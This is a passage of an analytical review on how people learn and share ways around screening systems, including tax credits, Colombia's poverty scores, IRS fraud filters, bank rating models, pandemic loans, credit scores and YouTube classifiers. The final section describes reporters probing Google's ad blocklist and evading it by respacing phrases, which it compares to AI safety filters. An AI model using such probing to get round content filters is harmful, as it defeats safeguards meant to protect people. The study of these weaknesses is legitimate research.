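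Employees also reacted to the birth of a child, but by changing how much they actually earned. Chetty and colleagues estimate that these changes raised total refunds by about 5 percent on average across the country, and that most of the increase came from low earners who earned more. Knowledge of the same schedule produced both misrepresentation, as when a self-employed parent invents income, and the response the credit's designers presumably hoped for, as when an employee takes extra shifts.

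### Neighbours, distant friends and tax preparers

The density of claimants predicted bunching better than any of the census variables that Chetty and colleagues tried. An extra thousand claimants per square mile was associated with 1.93 percentage points more bunching. Dense and sparse areas had fairly similar levels of bunching in 1996, when the current schedule was new, but bunching then grew much faster in the dense areas. The rate of tax cheating by people who didn't claim the credit explained less than 1 percent of the variation in bunching, although the audit data behind that comparison weren't designed to represent individual states. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that claimants in dense areas have more people to learn from.

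Distant friends seem to matter as well. When a state introduces its own version of the credit, it often pays for publicity, so people there learn more about the federal credit too. In *The Impact of Social Networks on EITC Claiming Behavior*, Wilson (2019) studied whether claiming then changed in other states where those people had friends, using the number of Facebook friendships between each pair of US counties. For example, Prince George's County in Maryland had about 3.5 Facebook friends in North Carolina per resident, while neighbouring Montgomery County had 1.6. If friends pass on information, a new credit in North Carolina should affect claiming more in Prince George's County than in Montgomery County, even though it changes nobody's taxes in Maryland.

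Wilson found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure through friends raised the share of returns that both claimed the credit and reported self-employment income by 0.36 percentage points, or 8.7 percent. The total share claiming the credit didn't change, but reported incomes moved towards the level that brings the largest credit. Wilson's design makes it easier to tell influence from similarity between friends, because the policy changed only in the places where the friends lived. It still can't show what people told each other, because the data are at the county level and the Facebook ties also stand in for phone calls, emails and visits.

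Tax preparers may spread knowledge faster than friends do. Professionals prepared nearly 70 percent of the returns in Chetty and colleagues' main sample. Where the share of people using a preparer was 10 percentage points higher, bunching was about one point higher. It was higher even among people in those areas who did their own taxes, which would make sense if clients repeated what their preparers had told them. But preparers may also choose to open offices where refunds are already large, which could produce the same correlation.

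An earlier experiment by Chetty and Saez, which Wilson summarises, tested preparers more directly by having them explain to clients how the credit rises and falls with income. On average the explanations didn't change how much clients worked, but some preparers had large effects, which suggests that it matters who explains. But the experiment concerned published information and real work, so it doesn't show whether preparers can discover a secret screening rule or how often they help clients cheat.

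Unlike a filer's friends, preparers see many complete returns and often hear what happened to them, so a large firm could collect the 2,500 outcomes in the audit example without asking anyone to share their results. One preparer who finds a profitable entry, or wrongly thinks he has found one, can put it on hundreds of returns in a season.

### Who gamed Colombia's poverty score

Colombia's poverty scores showed a break at the cutoff of 47, but a family would have had little chance of working out the scoring formula alone. Most households had only one interview, and the formula combined about 24 answers in roughly 16 billion possible ways. Families were still the obvious people to suspect of gaming the scores, and there were stories of people hiding their possessions and borrowing each other's children for the interview.

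Camacho and Conover describe a widespread belief in the early years that having an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, whatever the score. Local politicians took advantage of this mistake, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the 1997 mayoral elections. There was no reliable sign of a break in the scores at 47 until 1998, after the government had explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. The break grew over the following years.

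Once officials had the formula, they could find one set of answers that gave a low score and reuse it. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, and all of them scored 31. They came from different neighbourhoods, yet the records gave them the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Claimants could hardly have arranged this among themselves, because they had to show identity papers, interviewers could see their homes, and someone in the office would have noticed 45,000 nearly identical questionnaires.

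Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Nearly all of their families scored below the cutoff, although only about half of people would be expected to, based on a 1993 national survey. Interviewers recorded 91 percent of the suspicious cases after 1997. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, they mostly matched the recorded scores, so whoever was cheating had usually changed the answers rather than just entering a lower total. A few municipalities instead recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced.

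The timing of the cheating also suggests that politicians were involved. A close previous mayoral race was linked to a larger break only in the six months before the next election, not in the six months before that or in the same months a year earlier. Families want benefits every year, so this pattern is hard to explain unless someone was using the scores to win votes. Mayors couldn't serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or prepare to run for another office.

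This evidence doesn't rule out cheating by claimants. Camacho and Conover estimate very roughly that three million people had their scores changed, about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys. Even if all 415,000 suspicious cases were false, they would account for only about a seventh of the three million. Some of the rest may have come from interviewers doing favours, or from families who had heard from an official which answers helped. Camacho and Conover focused on politicians and explicitly left open the possibility that individuals cheated too.

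Officials may also have had a way to learn the formula before the government explained it. Each municipality processed its own interviews with a program that calculated the scores, so an official could presumably have entered invented answers to see the resulting scores. If so, officials had almost unlimited trials for about three years, yet no clear break appeared until they had the formula. Perhaps nobody thought of testing the program. But the public was also learning, around the time the formula was released, that an interview alone didn't bring benefits. This gave politicians more reason to lower scores, and we can't fully separate the two causes based on timing.

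Colombia began a second census in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. It also restricted interviews before elections in certain municipalities, which doesn't require keeping the formula secret from the people who run the system.

### Fraud filters that keep changing

People who steal identities to claim tax refunds can experiment much more easily than ordinary filers. They can run another trial with each stolen identity, and they learn within weeks if a refund is held. The IRS screens for this fraud before paying refunds and keeps revising its filters. TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026) counted 76 identity-theft filters in the 2025 filing season. The filters selected about 7.5 million returns over 2024 and 2025, and the IRS says its work on these returns stopped $7 billion in fraudulent refunds.

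Closing a gap in a fraud filter can delay refunds for many more honest filers. The IRS noticed an increase in fraudulent returns with a certain feature, which is redacted in the published report. Some filters had been skipping returns with this feature, so the agency changed them in 2024. The number of such returns that the filters selected rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share that turned out to be legitimate rose from 22 to 50 percent. The number of selected returns that the IRS had not found legitimate roughly doubled, from about 61,000 to about 132,000, while the number of honest filers whose refunds were held rose nearly eightfold, from about 17,000 to 132,000.

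It isn't clear whether fraudsters noticed that returns with the feature got through and told each other, or whether fraud of that type grew for unrelated reasons. The counts are also provisional, since the IRS was still reviewing some of the returns.

Such errors are normal for these filters. Between 2018 and 2022, an average of 59 percent of the returns they selected were legitimate. In 2024 they stopped 2.4 million honest returns, or about 1.4 percent of all returns filed. Because fraud is rare, a filter may stop only a small share of honest returns and still stop more honest returns than fraudulent ones. *Fraud Detection Filters* (2019), by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, criticized false positive rates above 80 percent in some refund-fraud programs in 2018. These rates must be the share of selected returns that were honest, not the share of honest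 returns that the programs selected.

The number of thieves who get through is much harder to estimate. Of the 4.4 million returns selected in 2024, the IRS had confirmed only 185,000 as identity theft by late December. Subtracting the 2.4 million legitimate ones leaves about 1.8 million neither confirmed as theft nor cleared. If the agency can't classify many of the returns it holds, it will have even more trouble finding fraud among the returns it has already paid.

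The IRS also pools information, exchanging alerts about new schemes with state tax agencies, financial companies and the tax industry. In the 2025 fiscal year it received 312 alerts, and 94 of them led to action, such as a new filter or a check on particular accounts. Alerts from one state agency led the IRS to introduce filters in June 2024 that focused on tax preparers. A filter that looks at each return separately may miss a preparer who repeats the same false claim on many returns. The IRS also updated filters for the sick and family leave credit, the fuel tax credit and high-income tax withholding. In the 2024 fiscal year, the alerts helped stop $9.2 million in confirmed fraud and identify another $49.3 million in suspicious refunds, which are small sums compared with the billions that the filters protect.

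The extra vigilance delays honest filers' returns. In 2023 and 2024, those who had to prove their identity then waited an average of 13 days for the IRS to process their returns. In 2026, filters of all kinds froze more than 14 million returns, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*. But loosening the filters would expose other honest people to tax identity theft, whose victims have waited nearly two years on average for the IRS to resolve their cases. The Journal of Accountancy reported 316,000 unresolved cases at the end of the 2025 fiscal year.

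Some fraud gets through because the IRS doesn't yet have the records it needs to check returns, regardless of what fraudsters know about the filters. Payers don't have to submit reports of pension and certain gambling income until 31 March, but filing usually opens in January. By mid-April 2024, 15 million of the 20 million returns with pension income had come in before the matching reports were available, and they claimed more than $46 billion in refunds. The IRS estimates that an earlier deadline for these reports could protect another $944 million over ten years, and TIGTA recommended asking Congress for the change.

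## Repeated trials and social ties in lending

A loan officer can sometimes change an answer on a form and see the new result within a minute, which hardly any tax filer can do. Borrowers have fewer chances to experiment and rely more on what other people tell them. Lenders eventually find out who fails to repay, so researchers can check whether the people who got past a screener repaid their loans.

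### Loan officers who could try again

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examines almost 250,000 consumer loan applications at a European bank whose loan officers had no discretion over lending decisions. An officer typed in the customer's details, and a program returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The program rejected any application rated worse than the cutoff, and the officer couldn't overrule it. But she could change the details and ask for a new rating, and one application went through 69 trials.

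Officers had a financial incentive to keep trying. An earlier version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), reports that they could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary, which depended on the loans they made but not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for a successful application was about 20 times what an officer gained from a rating one notch better, so getting over the cutoff mattered most. The bank later checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, but its official systems kept only the last rating. A risk-management system that officers generally didn't know about saved every attempt, recording 442,255 trials for 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010.

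On 4 May 2009, for example, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with a net income of €1,900 a month and debts of €23,000. It failed because its rating was 12 and the cutoff was 11. Raising the entered income by €50 made no difference, but cutting the debts to €10,000 got the application through. The officer then tried €19,000, which failed, so he or she went back to €10,000 and made the loan 13 minutes after the first attempt. Berg and colleagues call this a striking case of manipulation, since the final figure clearly didn't correct an earlier mistake. The attempts also resemble the first steps of a bisection search. They showed the officer that this customer's debt limit lay between €10,000 and €19,000, and the officer had no reason to find it more exactly.

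The bank changed the cutoff during the study, which helps show that officers were responding to it. Until the end of 2008, a rating of 14 was good enough. In January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cutoff to 11 but did not change the rating formula or the officers' sales targets.

| First rating | Average trials, cutoff at 14 | Average trials, cutoff at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
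| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of trials jumped between ratings of 14 and 15 under the old cutoff, and between 11 and 12 under the new one. Officers also ran fewer trials for customers rated 15, who were now too far from the cutoff to be worth the trouble. Applications that failed the first time got roughly 30 percent more trials than those that passed, after accounting for differences between customers, loans and officers.

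Of the roughly 35,000 applications that fell short of the cutoff at first, 16 percent eventually met it. The part of the rating based on income, costs, assets and debts improved, while the parts based on the customer's outside credit score and account history hardly changed. Officers also made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on the bank's own records.

Default rates suggest that officers did not retry only to fix mistakes. If they had, loans that took several trials should have defaulted no more often than others with the same final rating. At the old cutoff of 14, 12.15 percent of the loans that took more than two trials defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09 percent of those that took one or two. At a rating of 12, where nobody needed to retry, the difference was only about half a percentage point. When the cutoff moved to 11, a gap appeared at that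 rating, with default rates of 10.11 percent for loans that took more than two trials and 7.83 percent for the others.

Defaults were also more common when officers made their changes quickly and when they lowered the recorded costs or debts. Officers could lower these by leaving something out, whereas they needed a document to add income. The customer's first rating helped predict default, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not.

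An officer could produce some of this pattern without lying. If she estimates a customer's living costs several times and stops at the first estimate that passes, she will tend to keep estimates that are too low, and the bank will make the same bad loans as if she had lied.

The program immediately showed officers whether an application had passed and how close its rating was to the cutoff, so they only had to learn which entries changed the rating. Officers who had run more trials in the previous three months made loans that defaulted more often, even when the number of trials on the loan was the same. Berg and colleagues think that practised officers needed fewer attempts to get the rating they wanted, although busy officers may also have checked less carefully. Officers with weak sales also manipulated more towards the end of the year, according to the 2020 version, so knowledge wasn't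 the only factor. That version estimates that manipulation lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Neither version measures whether colleagues taught each other, so the study is mainly evidence of what individuals do when trials take little effort.

### Copied applications for pandemic loans

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program provided $793 billion in forgivable loans to small businesses. Banks and online lenders handled the applications. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, examined 11.5 million of these loans and looked for four warning signs:

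- The borrower was a company without a valid registration.
- Several loans went to the same home address.
- The pay per employee that the loan implied was far above normal for the industry and area.
- The borrower had reported a very different number of employees to another relief programme, which paid grants per employee.

These signs can flag honest borrowers and miss careful cheats. On average, 12.4 percent of loans had at least one sign, but the share ranged from 6.1 percent in Los Angeles County to 31.7 percent in Cook County, which includes Chicago.

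To find out whether suspicious loans followed social ties, Griffin and colleagues used Facebook friendships between zip codes. They divided the number of friendships between two zip codes by the product of their numbers of Facebook users, because large places have many friendships with each other simply by being large. They then calculated each zip code's exposure to suspicious lending elsewhere:

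exposure of i = Σ S(i,j) × F(j) / Σ S(i,j).

Here S(i,j) is the strength of the ties between zip codes i and j, F(j) is the number of suspicious loans per resident of j, and the sums cover every zip code except i. Within the same county, a zip code with one standard deviation more exposure had about 1.07 standard deviations more suspicious loans per resident. Once Griffin and colleagues accounted for friendships, physical closeness to places with many suspicious loans made almost no difference.

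Social ties also predicted where suspicious lending would grow. Griffin and colleagues identified the zip codes with the highest rates of suspicious loans in the programme's first month. Among the remaining zip codes, they matched those strongly tied to these places with weakly tied ones that had the same initial rate. By the end of the programme in mid-2021, 35 percent of loans in the strongly tied zip codes were suspicious, compared with less than 20 percent in the weakly tied ones.

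This happened much faster than bunching spread among tax filers, where it took thirteen years to nearly triple. In the median county, the suspicious share of online lenders' loans rose from 6.9 percent in April 2020 to 28.7 percent in May 2021. For traditional lenders, it rose only from 6.1 to 10.0 percent. Part of the rise may reflect a change in who applied, because the programme's last round attracted many new borrowers.

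### Shared circumstances or shared information

Friends tend to be alike, so the Facebook ties might just link places with similar problems or similar attitudes to government money. Griffin and colleagues controlled for income, poverty, education, unemployment, population density and the non-white share of the population, and the result barely changed. They also measured how similar each pair of zip codes was on these characteristics. This similarity predicted suspicious lending by itself, but not once they included friendships. The results were also similar when they used only ties to places more than 500 miles away. This makes a local advertising campaign or a dishonest neighbourhood accountant an unlikely explanation, but distant friends can still resemble each other in ways that census data don't record.

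The details of the loans are harder to explain by similarity between places, because hardship may lead people in two cities to cheat but doesn't lead them to invent the same business. One online lender, Cross River Bank, made 4,299 first loans of exactly $20,000 to Illinois businesses listed as insurance agencies or brokerages, almost all with one employee. Counties with close ties to Cook County had more Cross River loans with the same combination of industry, amount and staff. All the other lenders in the country together made only 392 such loans.

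They may not all have invented it themselves, however. Someone who filed applications for many people could have reused the same details, and the borrowers might have learned only which helper to hire. Griffin and colleagues studied such helpers in a separate disaster-loan programme, which recorded the agents who assisted borrowers. Of the 712 agents with at least 25 loans, nearly a quarter had no suspicious loans, but 34 had rates of 20 percent or more. If suspicious loans had been spread among agents by chance, only one or two agents would have had rates that high. Agents with more suspicious loans in the past also had more later. A few agents could therefore spread a practice widely, as tax preparers can.

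People also discussed the relief programmes openly on social media. Griffin and colleagues used names to match 17,615 members of 136 public groups to their loans. Suspicious loans were more common among members of groups that advertised "methods" or "sauce", slang for ways to get money, than among members of groups that helped people fill in forms. But people who already intended to cheat may have looked for the first kind of group, so the difference doesn't prove that the groups changed anyone's behaviour.

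Connected places also tended to use the same online lenders. A zip code with one standard deviation more exposure to loans from Womply or BlueAcorn, two large online platforms, had about one standard deviation more of that platform's loans per resident. The link was not significant for Bank of America or JPMorgan Chase. Many posts recommended particular online lenders for easy approval, which would explain the difference. The two platforms also seem to have advertised heavily on social media, and honest borrowers may have recommended them too. Even so, the choice of lender and the identical applications together are strong evidence that friends passed information to each other and were not just alike.

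This information had little to do with the exact position of a decision boundary. The data cover only loans that lenders made, not applications they refused, so they can't show whether copied applications passed more often than others, and some of the "methods" may have been useless.

The better-supported explanation is that people learned which screeners were weak. Suspicious lending spread along social ties almost entirely through online lenders rather than traditional ones. If ties had only spread a willingness to cheat, we would expect suspicious lending to spread at traditional lenders too, unless their checks stopped it. Some people were also learning, or guessing, about punishment. One Reddit post argued that the government couldn't possibly prosecute everyone, which is a guess about enforcement rather than about how applications are screened.

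Some of the groups' members stayed interested after the programme closed. Griffin and colleagues divided the pandemic groups into quarters by the rate of suspicious loans among their members. In the top quarter, 9.6 percent of users had joined groups about other suspicious ways of making money by 2022–23, compared with 1.1 percent in the bottom quarter. Some of the people who encounter the next weak screener may therefore already know where to exchange tips.

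### What borrowers know about their credit scores

An ordinary borrower can't keep changing her credit file to see how the formula responds. But she can often see her score, which is more informative than a refusal, and score makers publish some general information. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) explains that US scoring formulas are secret, but the law requires consumers to be told the four main factors that may affect their score. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) reports that FICO's score, the best-known in America, gives 35 percent of the weight to payment history, 30 percent to amounts owed, 15 percent to the length of the credit history and the rest to other factors. A borrower can't work out from these percentages how many points she would gain by paying off one card.

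They also don't show how well the score predicts default. *Credit Scores* (2024) notes that no performance figures are public. It compared a widely used score with a machine-learning model that predicted default better, and concluded that the score put 41 percent of consumers in the wrong risk category. The errors were worse for people with low scores, who have the most reason to seek advice. The 41 percent estimate depends on the new model's predictions, but it suggests that a borrower can raise her score a good deal without becoming much safer to lend to, or become safer without her score improving.

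Borrowers use forums, including one that FICO runs, to try to work out how scoring works. A common question there is whether it helps to become an authorized user, someone who may use another person's credit card without being liable for the debt. In the thread *Authorized Users and FICO Scoring, Finally a straight answer?*, one member concluded that such an account adds to the number of accounts on file but that its age, balance and credit limit don't count. The member cited an email from FICO and their own file, where two such accounts had made no noticeable difference, and guessed that people with only one or two accounts of their own might benefit more. In *Authorized user used to boost score*, another member thought FICO probably detected abuse by comparing names and addresses, but said they didn't know whether it checked at all.

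Neither member could test these theories properly. A score can change for many reasons in the same month, and a forum post leaves out most of the credit file. Even a large collection of posts might mislead readers if people mostly write when their scores surprise them.

### Renting a stranger's credit history

Being added to someone else's credit account could raise a person's credit score because of a rule meant to help married women. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires lenders to consider accounts that an applicant is authorized to use through a spouse. But credit files generally didn't show which authorized users were spouses, so scoring models counted the account's whole history for every authorized user, even one added the day before. In 2007, companies began charging people with poor credit to be added to strangers' accounts, a practice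 known as piggybacking. The customer received neither a card nor the account number, and the account holder got part of the fee.

Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how much this could help. The Federal Reserve economists used 232,467 credit records from 2003 and a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial ones. Its scores are percentiles, so a score of 40 means 40 percent of people score the same or lower. The economists added an imaginary account to each record. The account was sixteen years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments.

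The average score rose by 6.9 points. People whose own oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from an average of 37.9. Those with no more than two accounts of their own went from 44.6 to 64.0. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest group, moved up to near-prime, and more than a third of near-prime borrowers moved up to prime or better.

People who had recently missed payments gained much less. Among subprime borrowers with two or more delinquencies in the past two years, only 7.9 percent moved up to near-prime. The product worked best for people with hardly any credit history, although the companies were selling it to people with poor credit histories.

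The forum member's guess was therefore good, at least for the model Avery and colleagues used. People with more than ten accounts of their own gained only about 3.5 points on average, and about half of them saw their scores barely change. People could truthfully report either that an added account did nothing, if they had a long credit history, or that it produced a large jump, if their file was new. But the claim that an account's age doesn't count would have been wrong for older scores, and the simulation can't test it for newer ones.

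Avery and colleagues chose an unusually good account to get a reasonable upper limit, so real customers would probably have gained less. The study shows that the scoring method had a large weakness, but the researchers couldn't find out how many people had paid for such accounts.

### How the score makers responded

Fair Isaac, as FICO was then called, first responded by no longer counting authorized-user accounts. American Banker reported that it made the change because major lenders had complained about companies that sold piggybacking. A former Fair Isaac manager blamed the card issuers, who could have asked how new users were related to the account holder.

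Dropping the accounts would have affected far more people than those who cheated, since more than a third of the people in Avery and colleagues' sample had at least one. When the researchers rebuilt their model without the accounts, its predictions became slightly worse, especially for people with short or thin credit histories. An honest young borrower with few accounts of her own would therefore have had one of the stronger reasons to object.

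In 2008 FICO announced that its new score, FICO 08, would count authorized-user accounts after all but would reduce the effect of tampering. FICO estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorized users, but it didn't explain how the score would distinguish them from strangers who had paid to be added, so forum members were still guessing. The rival VantageScore had avoided the problem by leaving the accounts out, and Equifax, one of the credit bureaus, used the scandal to advertise this in a statement that insideARM published.

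News of the first change seems to have travelled further than news of the second. A blogger at Consumerism Commentary waited several months for news outlets to correct their reports that FICO 08 would ignore authorized-user accounts, and found no corrections. People who relied on those reports would have wrongly believed that the score ignored these accounts, as the company had originally planned.

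Sellers also exaggerated. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued RCA Credit Services for claiming that piggybacking would always raise FICO scores into the 700s. Duque-Ribeiro writes in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* that, in FICO's simulations, this rarely happened quickly to people who started with low scores. The court ruled against RCA. Duque-Ribeiro ran FICO's scoring business and had an interest in making the score look robust. But Avery and colleagues had also found small gains for people with recent missed payments, so the sellers' promise was probably false for many of the customers most likely to believe it.

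### Better borrowers and better scores

Advice to rent a place on a stranger's credit card account can improve only the customer's score, whereas advice to pay off debt can also make her a safer borrower. A customer who rents a place can't use the card, isn't responsible for the debt and learns nothing about managing it, so her score rises for a reason unrelated to her own behaviour.

Family accounts are less clear. A teenager on a parent's card may learn to manage credit, and a spouse may help pay the bills. Even if neither happens, the account may show that the borrower has someone to turn to in an emergency. Forum members disagreed about which arrangements were acceptable. In the thread *Piggybacking*, one member argued that people should earn their scores and not profit from somebody else's work. A married member replied that some cards don't allow joint accounts, so couples use authorized-user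 status instead, but thought it odd to put an 18-year-old on a 20-year-old account.

Repayment records could in principle settle such arguments. At the European bank, the ratings officers got by retrying didn't predict repayment any better than the first ones, so the extra points meant little. The same comparison would be much harder for rented accounts. Avery and colleagues mention a 2007 Fitch Ratings study that found authorized-user accounts in the files of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on mortgages. But such accounts were common among borrowers in general, and credit files didn't show which ones people had paid for.

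## Organised testing and shared theories among content creators

A creator who posts every day gets more trials in a month than most borrowers get in a lifetime, and can sometimes see a result within the hour. A few creators have run tests with thousands of trials, which revealed real quirks in platforms' screeners. But most of what creators believe comes from talking to each other, and they may never find out why a video failed.

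Several systems judge the same video. A moderation system can remove it. On YouTube, another classifier decides whether it is suitable for advertising. If it isn't, the creator loses her share of the advertising revenue, which creators call demonetisation. A recommender chooses whom to show the video to. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) notes that TikTok users often lump moderation and recommendation together as "the algorithm". The difference matters because a creator can see that a platform has removed or demonetised her video but has to guess whether it has limited the video's reach.

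### Algorithmic gossip

In *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) used "algorithmic gossip" to mean the theories and strategies about recommenders that creators work out together to keep their views and income steady. Bishop interviewed ten British beauty and lifestyle vloggers and nine people who worked around them, such as talent agents, and followed more than thirty vloggers online between 2015 and 2018.

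One of the vloggers, Astrid, described asking friends whether they were having a terrible week too. If they were, YouTube had probably changed something; otherwise, the problem was probably her own videos. Asking friends is sensible because it gives her a comparison group, although a sunny weekend could also lower everyone's views at once.

Vloggers also collected data from their fans. Many vloggers suspected that YouTube had stopped putting every new video in subscribers' inboxes. In 2017 the American vlogger Rachel Levin asked subscribers to tweet pictures of their inboxes and got 41 images, some irrelevant. The next year Carly Rowena, a British vlogger, asked her Instagram followers in a poll whether a recent video had reached them. YouTube didn't confirm any change, but Bishop thinks the pictures contain evidence of one. A picture of an inbox is better evidence than a low view count because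 it shows directly whether the video was there.

Other theories started with much less evidence. When a vlogger worried on Twitter that she was posting too many low-quality videos, another reassured her that there was "something in the YouTube playbook" about rewarding fifteen minutes of content a week. Both had large followings, so a half-remembered rule reached many people who could not check it.

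Access to better information depended on money and status. Successful vloggers had closed Facebook groups, some of which admitted only people with enough subscribers. The Internet Creators Guild, a membership organisation, gave its members a log of changes that creators thought they had noticed, but it charged $75 to $500 a year. A vlogger who had been a student when the guild started couldn't afford to join and said she knew nothing about algorithm changes. *Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) describes self-styled experts who build careers by selling theories of YouTube's algorithm to other creators. These experts have a reason to keep producing theories whether or not anyone can test them.

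Several vloggers believed that YouTube favoured beauty videos. One started making them because people told her they did well. Astrid, who mostly talked about books, said that her occasional videos in the beauty style got about five times as many views as anything else she made. But more people may want to watch beauty videos, in which case the recommender is only following demand. A vlogger gets the views either way, so the distinction matters less to her than to someone trying to learn what the recommender does. Bishop studied how such beliefs shape videos, not whether they are true.

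A widely shared belief doesn't always change behaviour. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) found that creators thought replying to hostile comments or ignoring them was better for a video's visibility than deleting them. But their beliefs about what the algorithm rewarded didn't predict which of the three they did.

### Fifteen thousand titles

In 2019 three YouTube creators tested whether videos lost advertising when their titles contained words about LGBTQ people. The creators were Nerd City, a commentary channel with 700,000 subscribers, and two smaller creators, InternetIsReal and Sealow. According to Tubefilter's *Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency*, the study took four months and used a channel that had never had trouble with demonetisation. They uploaded clips about two seconds long, with no sounds or images that could affect the result, and titled them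 with 15,296 different words and phrases. The clips were unlisted, so the public couldn't find them, but YouTube's classifier still assessed them. *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*, by Dunna, Keith and colleagues, reports that uploaders usually got the classifier's first decision on an unlisted video within an hour. This made it practical to run so many trials.

The classifier consistently demonetised clips titled "gay". It consistently allowed advertising on "transgender" and usually allowed it on "lesbian", "bisexual" and "queer". Many other results made no obvious sense. "Abortion" always lost advertising but "abortions" never did, and "bold" and "Colorado" lost it while some obscene insults kept it.

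The three creators then made up longer titles and changed one word in each, replacing "gay" with "happy" or "lesbian" with "friend". Every title that had failed now passed. This test is the strongest part of the study because the rest of each title stayed the same. An erratic classifier might pass some unchanged titles on a second try, but it would be unlikely to pass all of them.

YouTube denied having a list of LGBTQ-related words that trigger demonetisation. It said its machine learning system sometimes made mistakes, which successful appeals helped to correct. It also said it compared videos by LGBTQ creators with videos from the whole site before launching a new classifier. The denial and the word-swap results can both be accurate, since a classifier can learn to react to a word without anyone putting it on a list. Sealow thought this had happened. LGBTQ topics often come up in sexual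 discussions and in hate speech, both of which lose advertising, so a classifier trained on such examples could learn to flag the words themselves.

The design couldn't show how often real videos lost advertising because of these words. The test videos were two seconds of blank footage, so the classifier had to rely on the title, but an ordinary video also has speech, pictures and a description. YouTube also reassessed videos over the 48 hours after its first decision, and creators could ask for a human review. The swaps don't show that the classifier treated gay people worse than straight people, either. "Happy" has nothing to do with sexuality, so the classifier may have been reacting to sexual topics in general. To find out, the testers would have needed to swap in a word such as "heterosexual".

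The testers warned people not to treat their results as a list of "banned words on youtube", and Boing Boing's *YouTube demonetizing videos where LGBTQ keywords are said* repeated the warning. But the article's headline was about spoken words, and the large test had covered only video titles. The article's evidence about speech was one video by a user who already wasn't earning advertising money.

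### An audit from outside

Dunna and colleagues instead monitored real videos without submitting any. For about seven weeks in the summer of 2020, their program checked each of 354,884 videos from 9,695 channels at least once every two hours. At the time, YouTube showed advertisements only on videos that had passed its checks, so the program could tell a video's status from the advertising code on its page.

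About 0.5 percent of the videos lost advertising after going public. The rate was 0.512 percent for videos with LGBTQ terms in their captions, so there was no sign that the classifier penalised those terms. No single word in a title always led to demonetisation. The highest rate was for "spiderman", at 30.3 percent of 56 videos, and the rate for "mcgregor", the name of a famous fighter, was 25.4 percent. Dunna and colleagues suspect that many of the videos about sporting events and films lost advertising because they used copyrighted footage. A creator who saw only the titles might have concluded that "mcgregor" was a forbidden word.

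The audit and the word test mostly covered different decisions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The testers saw the classifier's first decision on an unlisted clip, before anyone could watch it, while the audit started when a video became public. Nearly 41,000 of the audited videos never had advertising while they were being monitored. Dunna and colleagues couldn't tell whether the classifier had already rejected these videos or their creators had chosen not to run advertisements. Creators could also change a rejected title while the video was still unlisted. If the classifier was rejecting titles that contained "gay", most of the effect could have occurred before the audit began. YouTube may also have fixed the problem in the year between the two studies.

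The LGBTQ comparison was also small. It covered 740 videos, and at a demonetisation rate of 0.512 percent, only about four of them were demonetised. The audit reports that YouTube restored advertising to 21.2 percent of the demonetised LGBTQ videos, compared with 30.1 percent overall. Four videos can't produce a rate of 21.2 percent, so at least one of the published figures must be based on a different count.

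The evidence was better for another common belief, that YouTube treats large channels more favourably. Channels with more than a million subscribers got advertising back on 41.2 percent of their demonetised videos, compared with 19.9 percent for channels with fewer than 100,000. Large channels also waited about half as long. This may reflect YouTube's publicly stated policy of giving priority to reviewing videos with a lot of traffic, rather than favouritism towards particular creators.

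Nobody can repeat the audit in the same way. In November 2020 YouTube began showing advertisements on videos whose creators weren't earning money from them, so the advertising code no longer reveals whether a video has passed.

### Google's advertising blocklist

Outsiders later lost another source of feedback as a direct result of testing. Advertisers can use a Google website to search for YouTube videos to advertise on. Two reporters at The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, noticed that some searches returned no results even though YouTube plainly had videos on the subject.

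Google showed advertisers the same page whether it had blocked a search or found no videos, but the underlying data were different. The reporters searched for random strings of letters to see what reply came back when there were no videos, and then for phrases that YouTube's rules forbid. Most of the forbidden phrases produced a different kind of empty reply, which let the reporters identify blocked searches.

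The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* reports that Google blocked only 28 of the 86 well-known hate terms its reporters tried. Small changes in spelling got past most of the blocks. When the reporters removed the spaces from 17 blocked phrases, ten returned a full set of results. This suggested that Google was matching text against a list written by hand, which is much easier to work out than a trained classifier. The list also blocked harmless searches. Leon Yin, one of the reporters, told Julia Angwin, The Markup's editor-in-chief, that Google blocked every phrase containing "Muslim", including "Muslim fashion", but allowed "Christian fashion".

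When the reporters asked Google for comment, it blocked more of the hate terms, leaving 14 available. After they asked about those, it blocked another 11. It also blocked dozens more phrases about racial and social justice, such as "Black excellence", and changed the reply so that newly blocked terms got the same one as gibberish.

The testing therefore helped Google close gaps, but it also led Google to hide the signal that had exposed them. Companies that run AI safety filters could do the same. If a search for a famous slogan finds no videos, people can still guess that Google has blocked it, but they can no longer tell when the phrase is obscure. Wrongful blocks on less familiar subjects thus became the hardest to discover.

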